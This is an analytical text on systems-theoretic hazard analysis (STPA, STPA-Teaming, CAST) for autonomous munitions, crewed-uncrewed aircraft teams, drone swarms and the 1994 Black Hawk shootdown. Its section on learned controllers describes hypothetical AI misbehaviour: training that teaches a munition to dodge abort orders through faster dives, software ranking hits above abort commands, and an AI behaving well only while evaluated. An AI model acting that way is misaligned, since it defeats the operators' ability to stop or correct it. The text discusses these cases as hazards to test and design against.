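| The operator does not abort when civilians are within the blast radius of the point of impact [H-1] | The operator aborts when the munition has too little battery left to reach its cleared landing area [H-2] | The operator's abort order arrives when the munition can no longer turn away and civilians are within the blast radius [H-1] | Not applicable: an abort is a single command |
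| | The operator aborts when the target is an approved rocket launcher about to fire and no one else is nearby [H-3] | The operator aborts just before a dive at civilians begins, when the software accepts abort orders only during a dive [H-1] | |

Each of these statements has the five parts that Leveson and Thomas require: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and the hazard. People most often forget the context. An analyst can't judge whether "the operator aborts" is safe without knowing how much battery the munition has left. Some analysts put the result where the context should be, as in "the operator does not abort, killing civilians", and a designer can't tell from this when the operator should have aborted. Others put the operator's belief there, as in "when she believes the street is empty". Her belief may explain the mistake, but it belongs in the next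 step, and the table should describe what is actually in the street.

The second column shows that stopping a weapon can be dangerous, though people tend to assume it is always safe. If the operator aborts late in the flight, the company's munition still has to come down somewhere, and it may crash in a village with its warhead armed. An engineer who makes the abort button easier to press therefore also has to consider how much battery the munition has left.

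The last column is empty because of a design choice. If the engineers had built the abort as a button that the operator must hold down, releasing it too soon would let the munition resume its attack, and the column would need an entry. Leveson and Thomas recommend checking every "not applicable" for this reason. The row for "suspend use" needs all four columns because a suspension lasts for some time, and brigade headquarters might lift it before the manufacturer has fixed the fault.

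Some control actions also involve a quantity, which can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. For example, brigade headquarters may set a search area so large that it includes a market, or so small that the munition cannot reach its target. An analyst interested only in the operator would leave this row blank, although a mistake in the search area affects every munition launched that day.

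Leveson and Thomas would keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work. The company's engineers might say that a slow operator is harmless because the software has learned to avoid people, but the entry would stay. Leveson and Thomas also describe the four types as provably complete, but that applies only to the columns and does not guarantee that the analyst will think of the low battery.

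If the other seven rows were as full as the one for "abort", the company would have 40 unsafe control actions. Each can be rewritten as a constraint on a particular controller, such as "The operator must not abort when the munition has too little battery left to reach its cleared landing area." But it would be unfair to impose this constraint on an operator whose screen does not show the battery level, so the analyst needs to find out why someone would break it.

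### Scenarios behind an unsafe action

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a good order could fail to take effect. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, suggests starting with a few broad scenarios and adding detail only where no solution is apparent. The analyst first asks whether the controller received correct feedback. If she did, the analyst asks why she would still make the unsafe decision. If she did not, the fault lies somewhere in the path that carries information to her.

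Suppose civilians are standing near the target and the operator does not abort. In one scenario, the picture clearly shows four people beside the vehicle, but her instructions tell her to abort only if she is certain they are civilians, and she cannot be certain in the time available. The fault is in the instructions, which she follows correctly. In another scenario, the radio link has frozen and her screen still shows a picture from the previous dive, with nothing to indicate its age. Training would not help in either case. The company needs a different rule for the first and a time stamp on the picture for the second.

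The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a real example of bad feedback. Leveson and Thomas describe how the sensors in the spacecraft's legs, which were meant to detect the landing, gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated this as a touchdown and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The designers could have expected the false signal, but it did not appear in the software's requirements.

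A correct and timely order can still go wrong on its way to the munition or after it arrives. An enemy may jam the radio, or the software may give priority to a different command. Leveson and Thomas describe a test in which a navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software, as designed, substituted a missile in a better position, which was live. No component failed, as at the English chemical reactor, but apparently nobody involved knew the software could do this.

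For civilian systems, Leveson and Thomas treat sabotage as an optional addition for analysts who want to include security. They ask how an adversary could block, forge or intercept each message. A weapons analyst cannot leave this question out, because jamming is routine in war and an enemy who learned to send false abort orders could switch off the company's munitions.

The most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "jamming", "tired operator" and "poor picture". Each may be tolerable alone, but a scenario combines them. For example, light jamming delays the picture by a second while the operator is still dealing with another munition, so she aborts too late. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (2016), Montes, a US Air Force major, thought that STPA needed more guidance on human contributions of this kind and added prompts about human engineering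 and about social and organizational influences on the person in control. One such influence on the company's operator might be a commander who asks her to justify every abort but never asks about a hit.

Thomas reports that people have found overlooked causes every time they have applied the newer method, in projects from nuclear power to software. He helped develop the method, so his report is weaker evidence than a comparison by outsiders would be. The newer method also takes longer to teach.

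### The timing check

One entry in the table describes an abort order that arrives too late. Whether this is rare or normal depends on how long each part of the loop takes. The company's munition takes the picture of its target 15 seconds before impact. The picture takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, she takes 8 seconds to decide, and her order takes 2 seconds to reach the munition. In the last 3 seconds before impact, the munition is too close and moving too fast to turn away.

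| Event | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|
| The munition takes the picture | 15 |
| The operator sees it | 13 |
| She orders the abort | 5 |
| The order reaches the munition | 3 |
| The munition can no longer turn away | 3 |

The margin is 15 − 2 − 8 − 2 − 3 = 0 seconds, so the order arrives at the last moment when it can still work. If the operator takes one more second, the munition will receive a valid order and hit the target anyway. If 8 seconds is the median decision time, about half of the justified aborts will fail. If two munitions begin their dives together and the operator deals with them one after the other, her second order will go out 3 seconds after the second munition has exploded and arrive 2 seconds later.

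Even with a live video feed, the operator could not act on anything that happens in the last 15 seconds before impact, because the delays and the final 3 seconds add up to 15. A pedestrian can walk about 20 metres in that time, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 200. The operator would therefore have to predict from the video who will be near the target at impact.

The operator's power to stop the munition is nominal, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that a human can abort every attack. She lacks the ability to act in time, one of the four conditions that any controller must meet. The company cannot fix this by placing a constraint on her. Requiring her to decide within 8 seconds only repeats the assumption that led to a margin of zero, and a shorter limit would push her to guess.

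The constraint therefore has to apply to someone who can change the numbers or keep the weapon away from places where they matter. In this control structure, that is the ministry, which approves the munition for types of terrain. The timing check fills in an entry in the ministry's row: "The ministry approves the munition for built-up areas when an abort order cannot reliably reach it in time [H-1]." Turned around, this becomes:

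> The ministry must not approve the munition for use where civilians may be present unless an abort order based on the operator's last usable picture reaches the munition at least 5 seconds before it can no longer turn away.

The 5 seconds allow for slow decisions and busy radio links, and tests should determine whether they are enough. With the present delays, the munition would have to take its picture 20 seconds before impact. At a dive speed of 50 metres per second, that is 1,000 metres from the target instead of 750. The same camera would show the vehicle at three quarters of the width, with a little over half as many pixels, and the operator might need longer to recognize it. Under the constraint, engineers could instead choose a slower dive, which would avoid the smaller image but give the enemy more time to shoot the munition down.

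Until they have made it, the ministry can still approve the munition for open country. Brigade headquarters then needs its own constraint, to set search areas only where nobody can get within the blast radius in 15 seconds. With a blast radius of 20 metres, the ground would have to be clear of pedestrians for about 40 metres around the target and of moving cars for well over 200 metres.

The ministry also needs better feedback. A yearly summary of strikes does not include delay times, so the ministry would not notice if jamming had doubled the uplink time. It should ask for the measured times of every abort, including failed aborts. Montes adds a test stage between design and field use to Leveson's model of the organization, and this would be a good place to measure how long operators take. A laboratory trial with one munition and a rested operator would probably underestimate this time.

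Finding such a problem on paper is far cheaper. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that 70–90% of safety-related design decisions are made during the concept stage. The estimate is old, but it fits this case well because the camera's range, the dive speed and the type of radio determine the margin, and engineers will have chosen all three long before the company receives its first munition.

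### When the controller is a learned model

The company's munition recognizes targets with a learned model, which is software that gets its behaviour from training, on examples or by trial and error, instead of from rules programmers wrote. The losses, the hazards and the table of unsafe actions stay the same, because a dive at civilians is equally bad whatever software starts it. But the fourth step is harder. An analyst can read ordinary software's rule for choosing a target and look for cases it handles badly, but a learned model has millions of numbers in place of that rule, so the analyst has to infer its behaviour from tests and its training data.

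Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list prompts for this purpose in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They took STPA's control loop, with a human controller supervising a process that contains an AI system, and went through its parts one at a time, asking how the AI could cause people to lose control. The table applies some of the causes they identified to the invented company.

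| Part of the loop | Cause | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| The human's way of deciding | The AI acts faster than the human can respond | The abort order has no margin |
| The human's way of deciding | People depend on the AI too much to restrict it | Brigade headquarters keeps using the munition after two doubtful strikes because it has nothing else with the range |
| The human's process model | Training rewarded something slightly different from the intended goal | The software detects long vehicles with something raised on top, including fire engines with their ladders up |
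| The human's process model | Conditions have changed since training | Snow covers the vehicles, and the training images came from summer |
| The controlled process | The AI ranks its goals differently from its designers | The software favours hits over obeying abort orders |
| Actuators and sensors | Messages arrive late or damaged | The operator sees a blurred picture |

The fire engine shows why testing may not help much. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, every long vehicle in them with something raised on top may be a rocket launcher. The software will then pass the test whether it has learned to recognize launchers or only their outline. If it has learned only the outline, an operator who has seen the test results will have a wrong process model, but good reason to believe it. To find out which it has learned, testers have to add pictures of fire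 engines, cranes and timber lorries, so somebody must first suspect that the software relies on the outline.

Training may also unintentionally teach the software to avoid aborts. Suppose engineers train it by trial and error in a simulator, reward it for each target destroyed and let a simulated operator abort some attacks. The software then loses a reward whenever an attack is aborted. Steep, fast dives leave less time to abort, so training may favour them, and that time could shrink with every new version. This scenario is invented, but it follows directly from the reward. Testers could check for it by measuring the length of dives as well as the hit rate.

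Updates need the same care. Barrett and colleagues tested their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. In one scenario, a supervisor adds a single keyword to the agent's instructions and the agent becomes worse at detecting threats in general. Similarly, retraining the munition's software to recognize one more type of vehicle could change how it classifies all the others. If the software is a learned model, "load the target list" may therefore call for a new round of tests, even though it looks like a minor clerical action in the control structure.

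Other causes on their list hardly apply to a small image recognizer. One is an AI that notices it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation ends. A program that only matches pictures with a list cannot do this, but the possibility deserves more attention if the army uses a general-purpose model to plan missions or choose search areas.

Barrett and colleagues' list covers only AI that a human controls, not AI that is itself an automated controller. The munition's software is both, since the operator controls it and it controls the wings and warhead. The prompts therefore cover the loop between the operator and the software, but not the loop between the software and the wings and warhead. Barrett and colleagues found the list straightforward to use on their imaginary agency and call it preliminary. They did not compare analysts with and without the list, so how much it adds is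 unknown.

An earlier demonstration from aviation covers the lower loop. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. They note that ordinary testing of such a system might take hundreds of billions of hours. Their design instead surrounds the network with protections that do not depend on it. A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the aircraft, a separate monitor watches for violations of the flight limits, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

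The filter changes the network's commands as little as possible. If the network asks for the command *u*<sub>des</sub>, the filter sends the command *u* that solves

minimize ‖*u*<sub>des</sub> − *u*‖² subject to BC<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every constraint *i*,

where *x* is the present state of the aircraft and each BC<sub>i</sub> is a condition that keeps it within a safety limit, such as a minimum distance from the other aircraft. When the network's command already meets every condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. The conditions have to look ahead. An aircraft may still be at a legal distance while closing in so fast that no manoeuvre can prevent a violation, and the filter has to act before that point. The company's abort has the same problem, because a munition 4 seconds from impact can still turn away but no order based on a new picture will reach it in time.

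The analysis of the flight test began with five kinds of accident and six hazards, from collision to lost test data, and led Hobbs and colleagues to add six signals to the design. Among other things, the crew would see the network's status and faults, and recorders would store what the network and the filter did. They also noticed that the crew might have to change the boundaries of the permitted airspace during a flight. Someone could then enter a boundary so close that the aircraft was bound to cross it, so they decided that the crew should receive a warning before the new boundary reached the filter. The findings are useful for a system that nobody had built yet, and they concern the connections around the network much more than the network itself.

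Some of the resulting requirements are still vague. One calls for "reasonable tolerance for small delays" in position reports, and others refer to contingency plans that do not exist yet. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial task, and they leave the acceptable error rates and the filter's tolerance for delay to the design stage. The company's timing check shows why these numbers should not be left unset for too long, since "reasonable tolerance" could mean a comfortable margin or none.

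The flight test is also much easier than combat. It takes place by day in clear weather, over a test range, with planned manoeuvres and no enemy. If the filter fails, control switches automatically to a pilot in the aircraft. The company's munition has no pilot on board, and its operator communicates with it over a radio link that an enemy is trying to jam.

A similar filter could still keep the munition within its search area, end the flight on time and carry out abort orders. It would do this without involving the learned model, so training could not teach the model to avoid these limits. The limits depend on position, time and a radio signal, which simple equipment can measure. But nothing on board directly measures whether civilians are within the blast radius. A filter for that would need a second recognizer, probably trained on similar images and likely to make some of the same mistakes,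 and the company would have to add it to the control structure as a sixth controller.

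## Analysing control shared between people and uncrewed aircraft

In the infantry company's control structure, every control action belonged to one controller. Only the operator could abort a dive and only brigade headquarters could suspend use, so an analyst could examine each action separately. But aircraft that fight as a team share their work, and two actions that are safe on their own can be dangerous together.

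Suppose a pilot flies a fighter with an uncrewed wingman, a second aircraft flown by its own software. Each aircraft carries a laser and bombs that steer towards a laser spot. The pilot marks a rocket launcher with her laser, and the wingman releases a bomb at it. While the bomb is falling, she moves the laser to another vehicle, a bus, to measure how far away it is. Measuring a distance harms nobody, and the wingman is supposed to bomb the launcher, but the bomb follows the laser spot to the bus.

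An analyst could include this accident in an ordinary STPA table by writing "when a bomb is following the spot" as the context for moving the laser, but nothing in the table prompts the analyst to think of it. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) describes an early attempt to find such conflicts systematically. The case study combined three driver-assistance systems for cars, and the analysis found conflicts that would have kept the systems from working on the road.

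### How STPA-Teaming works

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extended STPA to controllers that share a task. The extension, STPA-Teaming, changes how the analyst draws the control structure, lists unsafe actions and looks for their causes.

The control structure gains nine "collaborative dynamics", ways that team members affect each other's control. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi had already named them in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (2023). The examples in the table come from the invented pair of aircraft.

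| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The pilot and the wingman's software have to mean the same vehicle by "the target" |
| Lateral coordination | The two agree directly on who will mark and who will release |
| Mutually closing control loops | The pilot's laser guides a bomb that the wingman released |
| Shared authority | Either aircraft may attack the same launcher |
| Transfer of authority | The pilot hands the marking over to the wingman |
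| Dynamic authority | The wingman may attack without asking, but only inside a certain area |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The wingman leads the pair while the pilot's radar is broken |
| Dynamic membership | The wingman runs low on fuel and goes home |
| Dynamic connectivity | A mountain blocks the radio link between the aircraft |

Kopeikin and colleagues give each controller a model of its collaborators as well as a model of the process. The pilot needs to know that the wingman's bomb is in the air, and the wingman's software needs to register that she is about to move the spot. Without this information, they could hit the bus even if both had a perfect picture of the ground.

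Teams differ in structure too, and Kopeikin and colleagues sort them along seven dimensions, including who outranks whom, how much the members tell each other, and whether the same designers created them or they first meet in the field. Thomas (2024) describes flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft and AI agents that came from separate programmes. The agents learned to fly in simulation before engineers put them in the aircraft. The aircraft disables an agent that exceeds the limits on speed or altitude. The agent can also disable itself, and a remote pilot can disable it at any time. With three ways to stop the agent, at least one is more likely to work. An analyst would still have to ask who flies the aircraft afterwards, and how quickly the remote pilot learns that the agent has switched itself off.

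The next change is to examine combinations of control actions. If two controllers can each give two control actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of giving and not giving them. In the invented pair, the pilot and the wingman can each mark and release. Suppose the launcher is about to fire, nobody else is nearby and the plan calls for one bomb.

| Who acts | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
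| Neither releases | 4 | The launcher fires |
| One or both release, neither marks | 3 | Bombs fall without guidance |
| One releases, one marks | 4 | The bomb hits the launcher |
| One releases, both mark | 2 | Unsafe if the spots are on different vehicles |
| Both release, one or both mark | 3 | Unsafe if people arrive before the second bomb |

Only four combinations carry out the plan as intended. If a family walks up to the launcher, the only safe combinations become the four in which neither aircraft releases a bomb.

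Kopeikin and colleagues use a separate list for timing. It gives eight orderings for two controllers and two actions, such as one controller ending an action before the other ends a different one. The bus accident fits this example if the analyst counts the bomb's fall as part of "release", because the pilot stopped marking the launcher before the wingman's bomb had landed.

The lists soon become unmanageable. Three aircraft with three actions each have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, even ignoring timing. Kopeikin therefore wrote an algorithm that works at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. The table above takes a similar shortcut by starting with how many aircraft mark and release rather than which ones.

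### Gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches

The search looks for four kinds of authority problem. One is a gap, a necessary task that no member of the team performs. Suppose the pilot approves the launcher as a target and then turns to watch for enemy fighters. The wingman's software tracks the launcher but does not look for people. During the minute between approval and impact, no member of the team checks whether anyone has come near the launcher.

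An overlap arises when several members can do the same thing. For example, the pilot and the wingman both see the launcher and attack it. The second bomb lands half a minute after the first, when villagers have come to help the wounded. Designers often want some overlap, such as the three ways of disabling the agent in the flight tests, but duplicating an attack can harm more people.

Transfers are risky because the pilot and the uncrewed wingman may not switch roles at the same moment. For example, a pilot being chased by a missile might hand over the job of marking a launcher to the wingman and switch off her laser. If the wingman needs four seconds to find the launcher, the falling bomb has no laser spot to follow during that time. If she waits until the wingman's laser is on, the two lasers may mark different vehicles. The designers could require her to keep marking until the wingman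 confirms that it has detected her spot, but they would also have to decide what happens if she is shot down first.

A mismatch occurs when a member's authority does not fit the job. For example, the pilot may have to answer for every bomb the pair drops, even though her controls don't let her cancel an attack by the uncrewed wingman. Confused authority also contributed to the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown.

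Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming, an extension of STPA, to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same team had missed. This is encouraging because the extension directs attention to coordination, where ordinary STPA gives little guidance. But a second analysis of any system may find something new, and Kopeikin had also invented the method. A better test would give two similar groups of analysts the same aircraft and the same number of hours, with only one group using the extension.

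*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies the method to aircraft that exchange data by laser, which requires them to keep a clear line of sight and point at each other precisely. Bishop found that poor coordination, as well as broken parts, could cause the aircraft to lose the link. This is a second application of the method, but it came from the same university and had the same supervisor, Leveson.

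The need for such methods may grow. Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, in systems ranging from drone light shows to military swarms. They found that systems not yet in use tended to have more complex interactions than those already fielded, but they caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

### One operator and several aircraft

Shared work can go wrong even when one person is clearly in charge. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies ordinary STPA to a single operator supervising several aircraft. It cites early studies in which one person could directly control only four or five vehicles but supervise around 12, which helps explain the arrangement's appeal.

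In the model, the operator sets the mission, and software called a fleet controller proposes a plan for all the aircraft. The operator approves or rejects the plan, and the fleet controller passes approved plans to the aircraft. Because the model does not represent any particular product, the findings may apply to many designs. However, the analysis used no data from flights or simulators, and nobody had tested the findings on a specific design.

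The losses were a failed mission, death or permanent disabling injury, and lost or damaged equipment. For the operator's "approve" command, Johnson and colleagues give three examples of unsafe actions: withholding approval from a plan that meets the objectives, approving one that does not, and approving a good plan so late that it no longer works. The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, and three of them show how a late approval could happen:

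- A plan becomes urgent while it is waiting for approval, and nothing alerts the operator.
- The fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes checking it.
- The situation changes between approval and execution, perhaps because the operator approved the plan far in advance or because interference delayed the order.

The endless revisions show how two reasonable actions can fail together. The software updates the plan often to keep it current, and the operator checks it carefully because that is her job. But if the plan changes every 20 seconds and she needs 30 seconds to check it, she will never fully read a plan before it is replaced. She could get around this by approving plans unread, which would look to her headquarters like an improvement in speed.

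Johnson and colleagues derived 65 design recommendations and 64 questions. For example, they recommend alerting the operator when a task becomes urgent and ensuring that constant updates never leave the operator unable to respond. One of the questions is which controller should make sure that an approved command is still appropriate when the aircraft carry it out. In the invented pair, this question applies to the minute between approval and impact, when no one is watching.

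They also argue that early design should not rely on simulation alone, since it reveals only what the experimenters chose to test. Their own analysis was done on paper, so it cannot show which of the 130 scenarios would happen.

### Norwegian drone swarms

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied a course where they could observe people training and certifying as operators of Valkyrie, a swarm of small surveillance drones. They used STPA-Coordination, an extension of STPA from Kip Johnson's 2017 doctoral thesis. It examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding, and is separate from Kopeikin's method. In *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues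 (2024) stress that coordination is not the same as communication. For example, two operators who talk constantly can still send two drones to search the same road.

The Valkyrie drones can avoid collisions, land precisely and carry out surveillance without direct piloting. A fallback program takes over some decisions in difficult conditions. The mission operator assigns tasks and studies what the drones find, while the vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. Trainees switch between the two roles and manage up to three drones. Their five-day course consists of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator with the same control screen as the real drones, and two and a half days of flying.

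Stensrud and colleagues collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes, instructors' comments, and reviews held after each exercise. They looked most closely at two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other under low cloud with poor visibility.

The trainees followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines in both sessions, and the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link dropped or a battery ran low. The analysis still found three main problems. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially while switching roles, which delayed tasks. With several drones in the air, alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed operators, so they missed information or responded late. They were also unsure which sensor a drone would favour and whether it would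 continue a task it had started.

To address these problems, Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the screen show the status of each task and who has authority to command, and that the software filter and rank alerts. They also call for training scenarios with adversaries who change their behaviour, and for stronger automatic safeguards, including a program named "Captain Sully" after the principles of emergency landing.

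This is better evidence than an imagined system can provide, because real operators had these difficulties with real drones. But two sessions are too few to show how common the difficulties are. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the resulting design constraints and training measures improved predictability and clarified authority, but they do not report measuring operators before and after the changes. They also warn that simulators reproduce stress, time pressure and bad weather poorly, so skills learned in them may not carry over fully to live flying.

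### Combat wingmen and decisions to kill

Air forces are interested in "loyal wingmen", uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters, as in the invented pair. Researchers have begun to analyse them. Robertson used ordinary STPA in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, while Pennington and colleagues chose a loyal wingman as their test case for STPA-Coordination. Pennington's team recorded their analysis in a modelling language for complex systems, so that anyone could trace a hazard to the parts of the design behind it. The modelling took 54 hours, which is manageable for an aircraft programme, but the later steps demanded more creativity and knowledge of the system, and a real wingman would have far more details to model.

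The Norwegian swarm study builds on *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which it cites for work on air combat and teams of humans and AI agents. *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2024) discusses several ways of dividing work between fighter pilots and loyal wingmen, including one in which either side can take the initiative. *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) uses STPA to list the control responsibilities needed to fly an aircraft safely, then compares different ways of assigning them to the pilot and the automation.

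Most of this research is about flying safely or completing a mission, and much of it relies on models or simulators. The sample hazards in the 2021 study are an unfinished mission, structural damage, and aircraft flying too close together or too far apart. Military exercises have used Valkyrie to help direct fire, so a missed or misunderstood detection could eventually contribute to a death, but the certification sessions tested surveillance skills. Even for new kinds of civil aircraft, safe teamwork between people and machines requires a body of knowledge from reproducible research, according to *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025).

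An analyst studying a strike by the invented pair can reuse the lists of dynamics and combinations, but has to add hazards such as a bomb falling near civilians. The analyst would also need to know how often a pilot accepts a wingman's mistaken identification of a target, and how long she needs to notice the mistake while flying her own aircraft. These studies do not provide that data, and flight tests can establish whether two aircraft keep their distance without providing it.

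### Rules in the language of engineering

In 2016 Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had stalled partly because the participants lacked a shared technical language. Article 36 wanted operators to have "adequate contextual information", and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, wanted "full contextual and situational awareness", but neither phrase specifies what a designer should put on an operator's screen.

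Canellas and Haga proposed the language of cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines work together in complex systems. They adopted five requirements by the engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett for dividing functions between people and machines, whom they call "agents":

1. Each agent must be capable of every function it receives.
2. Each agent must be capable of performing all its functions together.
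3. The division must work with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The division must suit the way the work changes over time.
5. Designers must choose the division deliberately.

The infantry company's operator can just about abort one dive in time but not two at once, which shows why the first two are separate.

The requirements concern performance, so they do not settle whether a person must choose or approve each target. Canellas and Haga considered this an advantage, because governments that want a ban and those that want regulation could both use them. If the law reserved the decision to attack for people, designers would assign that function to a person and check that the person could perform it. But meeting the requirements would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is.

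The technical language did help them locate a disagreement. They listed the functions assigned to the human and to the weapon under the two campaign groups' definitions of meaningful human control and under three US classes of autonomous weapon. Either definition would have made all three classes illegal, because both gave a person the control over engaging targets that the US classes gave to the weapon. Diplomats could then argue about who should control engagement instead of about the word "meaningful".

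The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof objected to a similar scheme for describing autonomy in several dimensions, arguing that such precision is unnecessary and confusing in a legal document. Canellas and Haga replied that vague rules let governments and manufacturers obey the wording while ignoring its purpose. Their own list is not entirely precise, since "reasonable" teamwork could cause the same disputes as "adequate" information. Teamwork is also hard to design. Pritchett, in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, argues that systems with interdependent parts are harder to design than independent ones.

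Canellas and Haga also wanted designers to look for mismatches between an agent's authority (the functions it has to perform) and its responsibility (the outcomes it must answer for). Airline crews already face this mismatch, because they remain responsible for a flight while the autopilot makes many of the important control decisions. So does the fighter pilot who must answer for the wingman's bombs. Her air force could remove the mismatch by no longer holding her responsible for the wingman's attacks, or by giving her a way to cancel them, which unlike the first change would also make the people on the bus safer.

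## Tracing the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown through the layers of control

STPA looks for unsafe actions before a loss. For a loss that has already happened, STAMP has a second procedure called CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on STAMP. Like AcciMap, it is one of four systems methods in wide use for analysing accidents, according to *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019). Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, divides it into nine steps:

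1. Identify the system and the hazard involved in the loss.
2. Identify the safety constraints that should have prevented the hazard.
3. Draw the control structure that existed to enforce them, with each controller's responsibilities, control actions and feedback.
4. List the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Examine the equipment: what failed, which working parts interacted badly, and why the physical safeguards did not help.
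6. Climb the control structure, asking how and why each level allowed or contributed to the poor control below it.
7. Look at coordination and communication across the whole structure.
8. Find out how the system and its controls had changed over time.
9. Make recommendations.

Analysts do not have to finish one step before starting the next. If an army did an STPA before fielding a weapon, analysts can reuse the control structure from that STPA.

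Most of the analysis happens in step 6. For each constraint, the analyst finds either that nobody was responsible for enforcing it or that somebody was but did not enforce it adequately. For each doubtful decision, the analyst asks what the person knew, what information was missing, what pressures they faced, and why any part of their process model was wrong. Leveson assumes that people rarely mean to cause accidents, so what they did probably made sense to them at the time.

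Climbing the layers of control also shows the analyst whom to include. In one accident Leveson mentions, an aircraft took off from the wrong runway at an airport under construction. The pilot's map was out of date, so the analysts looked at the company that supplied it and then at the regulator's procedures for keeping maps current.

### The shootdown

The best-known military example of this kind of analysis concerns an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. No autonomous weapon was involved, and both pilots flew past the helicopters and looked at them before firing. The case still matters because control failed while nearly all the equipment worked, in an operation that already had many of the safeguards people propose for autonomous weapons: cautious rules of engagement,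 a requirement to identify targets by eye, and a supervisor with the authority to stop an attack.

Leveson, Allen and Storey (2002), in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, applied STAMP to the shootdown, and Leveson's book has a longer version of the analysis. They cite an official familiar with the inquiries who said investigators had identified over 130 mistakes. Both versions reinterpret evidence others had gathered, mainly the official accident report, a review for Congress, and books by Scott Snook and by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims.

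After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from the airspace north of the 36th parallel to protect Kurdish refugees. Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, Army helicopters carried people and supplies, and a radar aircraft directed the traffic. The hazard was that a pilot would mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat and shoot at it. The table shows a simplified version of the control structure meant to prevent this.

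| Level | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Task force commander | Coordinate Air Force aircraft with Army helicopters |
| Air Force and Army headquarters | Share flight plans and give all pilots consistent instructions |
| Airborne commander, on the radar aircraft | Make sure pilots follow the rules of engagement; stop an attack if necessary |
| Radar controllers, on the same aircraft | Track everything in the zone and tell fighter pilots what is friendly |
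| Pilots | Identify an aircraft before firing at it |

The helicopters entered the zone first. They stopped at the Army's headquarters in Zakhu, just inside Iraq, and then set off for Irbil, much deeper in the zone. The F-15 pilots arrived about an hour after the helicopters entered, with orders to check for Iraqi aircraft before the rest of the day's flights. Two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar showed a slow, low-flying aircraft. Neither his equipment nor the radar controllers confirmed that it was friendly. He flew past, saw what he took for two Hinds, a Russian type of helicopter that Iraq used, and fired at one. His wingman fired at the other. The encounter lasted about seven minutes.

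### Radios and identification codes

Each aircraft carried a transponder, which answers an electronic challenge with a coded signal. Pilots that day were supposed to switch from code 42 to code 52 when they entered the zone, but the helicopter crews were still using 42. They had also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft travelling to and from the zone, so they could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them with the radar controllers. An investigator who stopped here would record two mistakes by the helicopter crews.

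The accident board concluded that the wrong code had prevented a reply to the F-15s' challenges. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the review for Congress, found this conclusion incorrect. An Air Force analysis had shown that, with the settings the pilots described, some of their challenges should have produced a reply regardless of the code. The radar aircraft was receiving friendly signals from the helicopters at the same time.

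The lead pilot also tried a separate, encrypted mode of identification, meant to tell friend from enemy. It indicated a friendly aircraft for about a second and then stopped, and nobody has established why. In tests a few days later, the lead aircraft's equipment worked, but the wingman's could not display encrypted replies from a test set. Mountains may also have blocked the signals.

### Following the wrong frequency upwards

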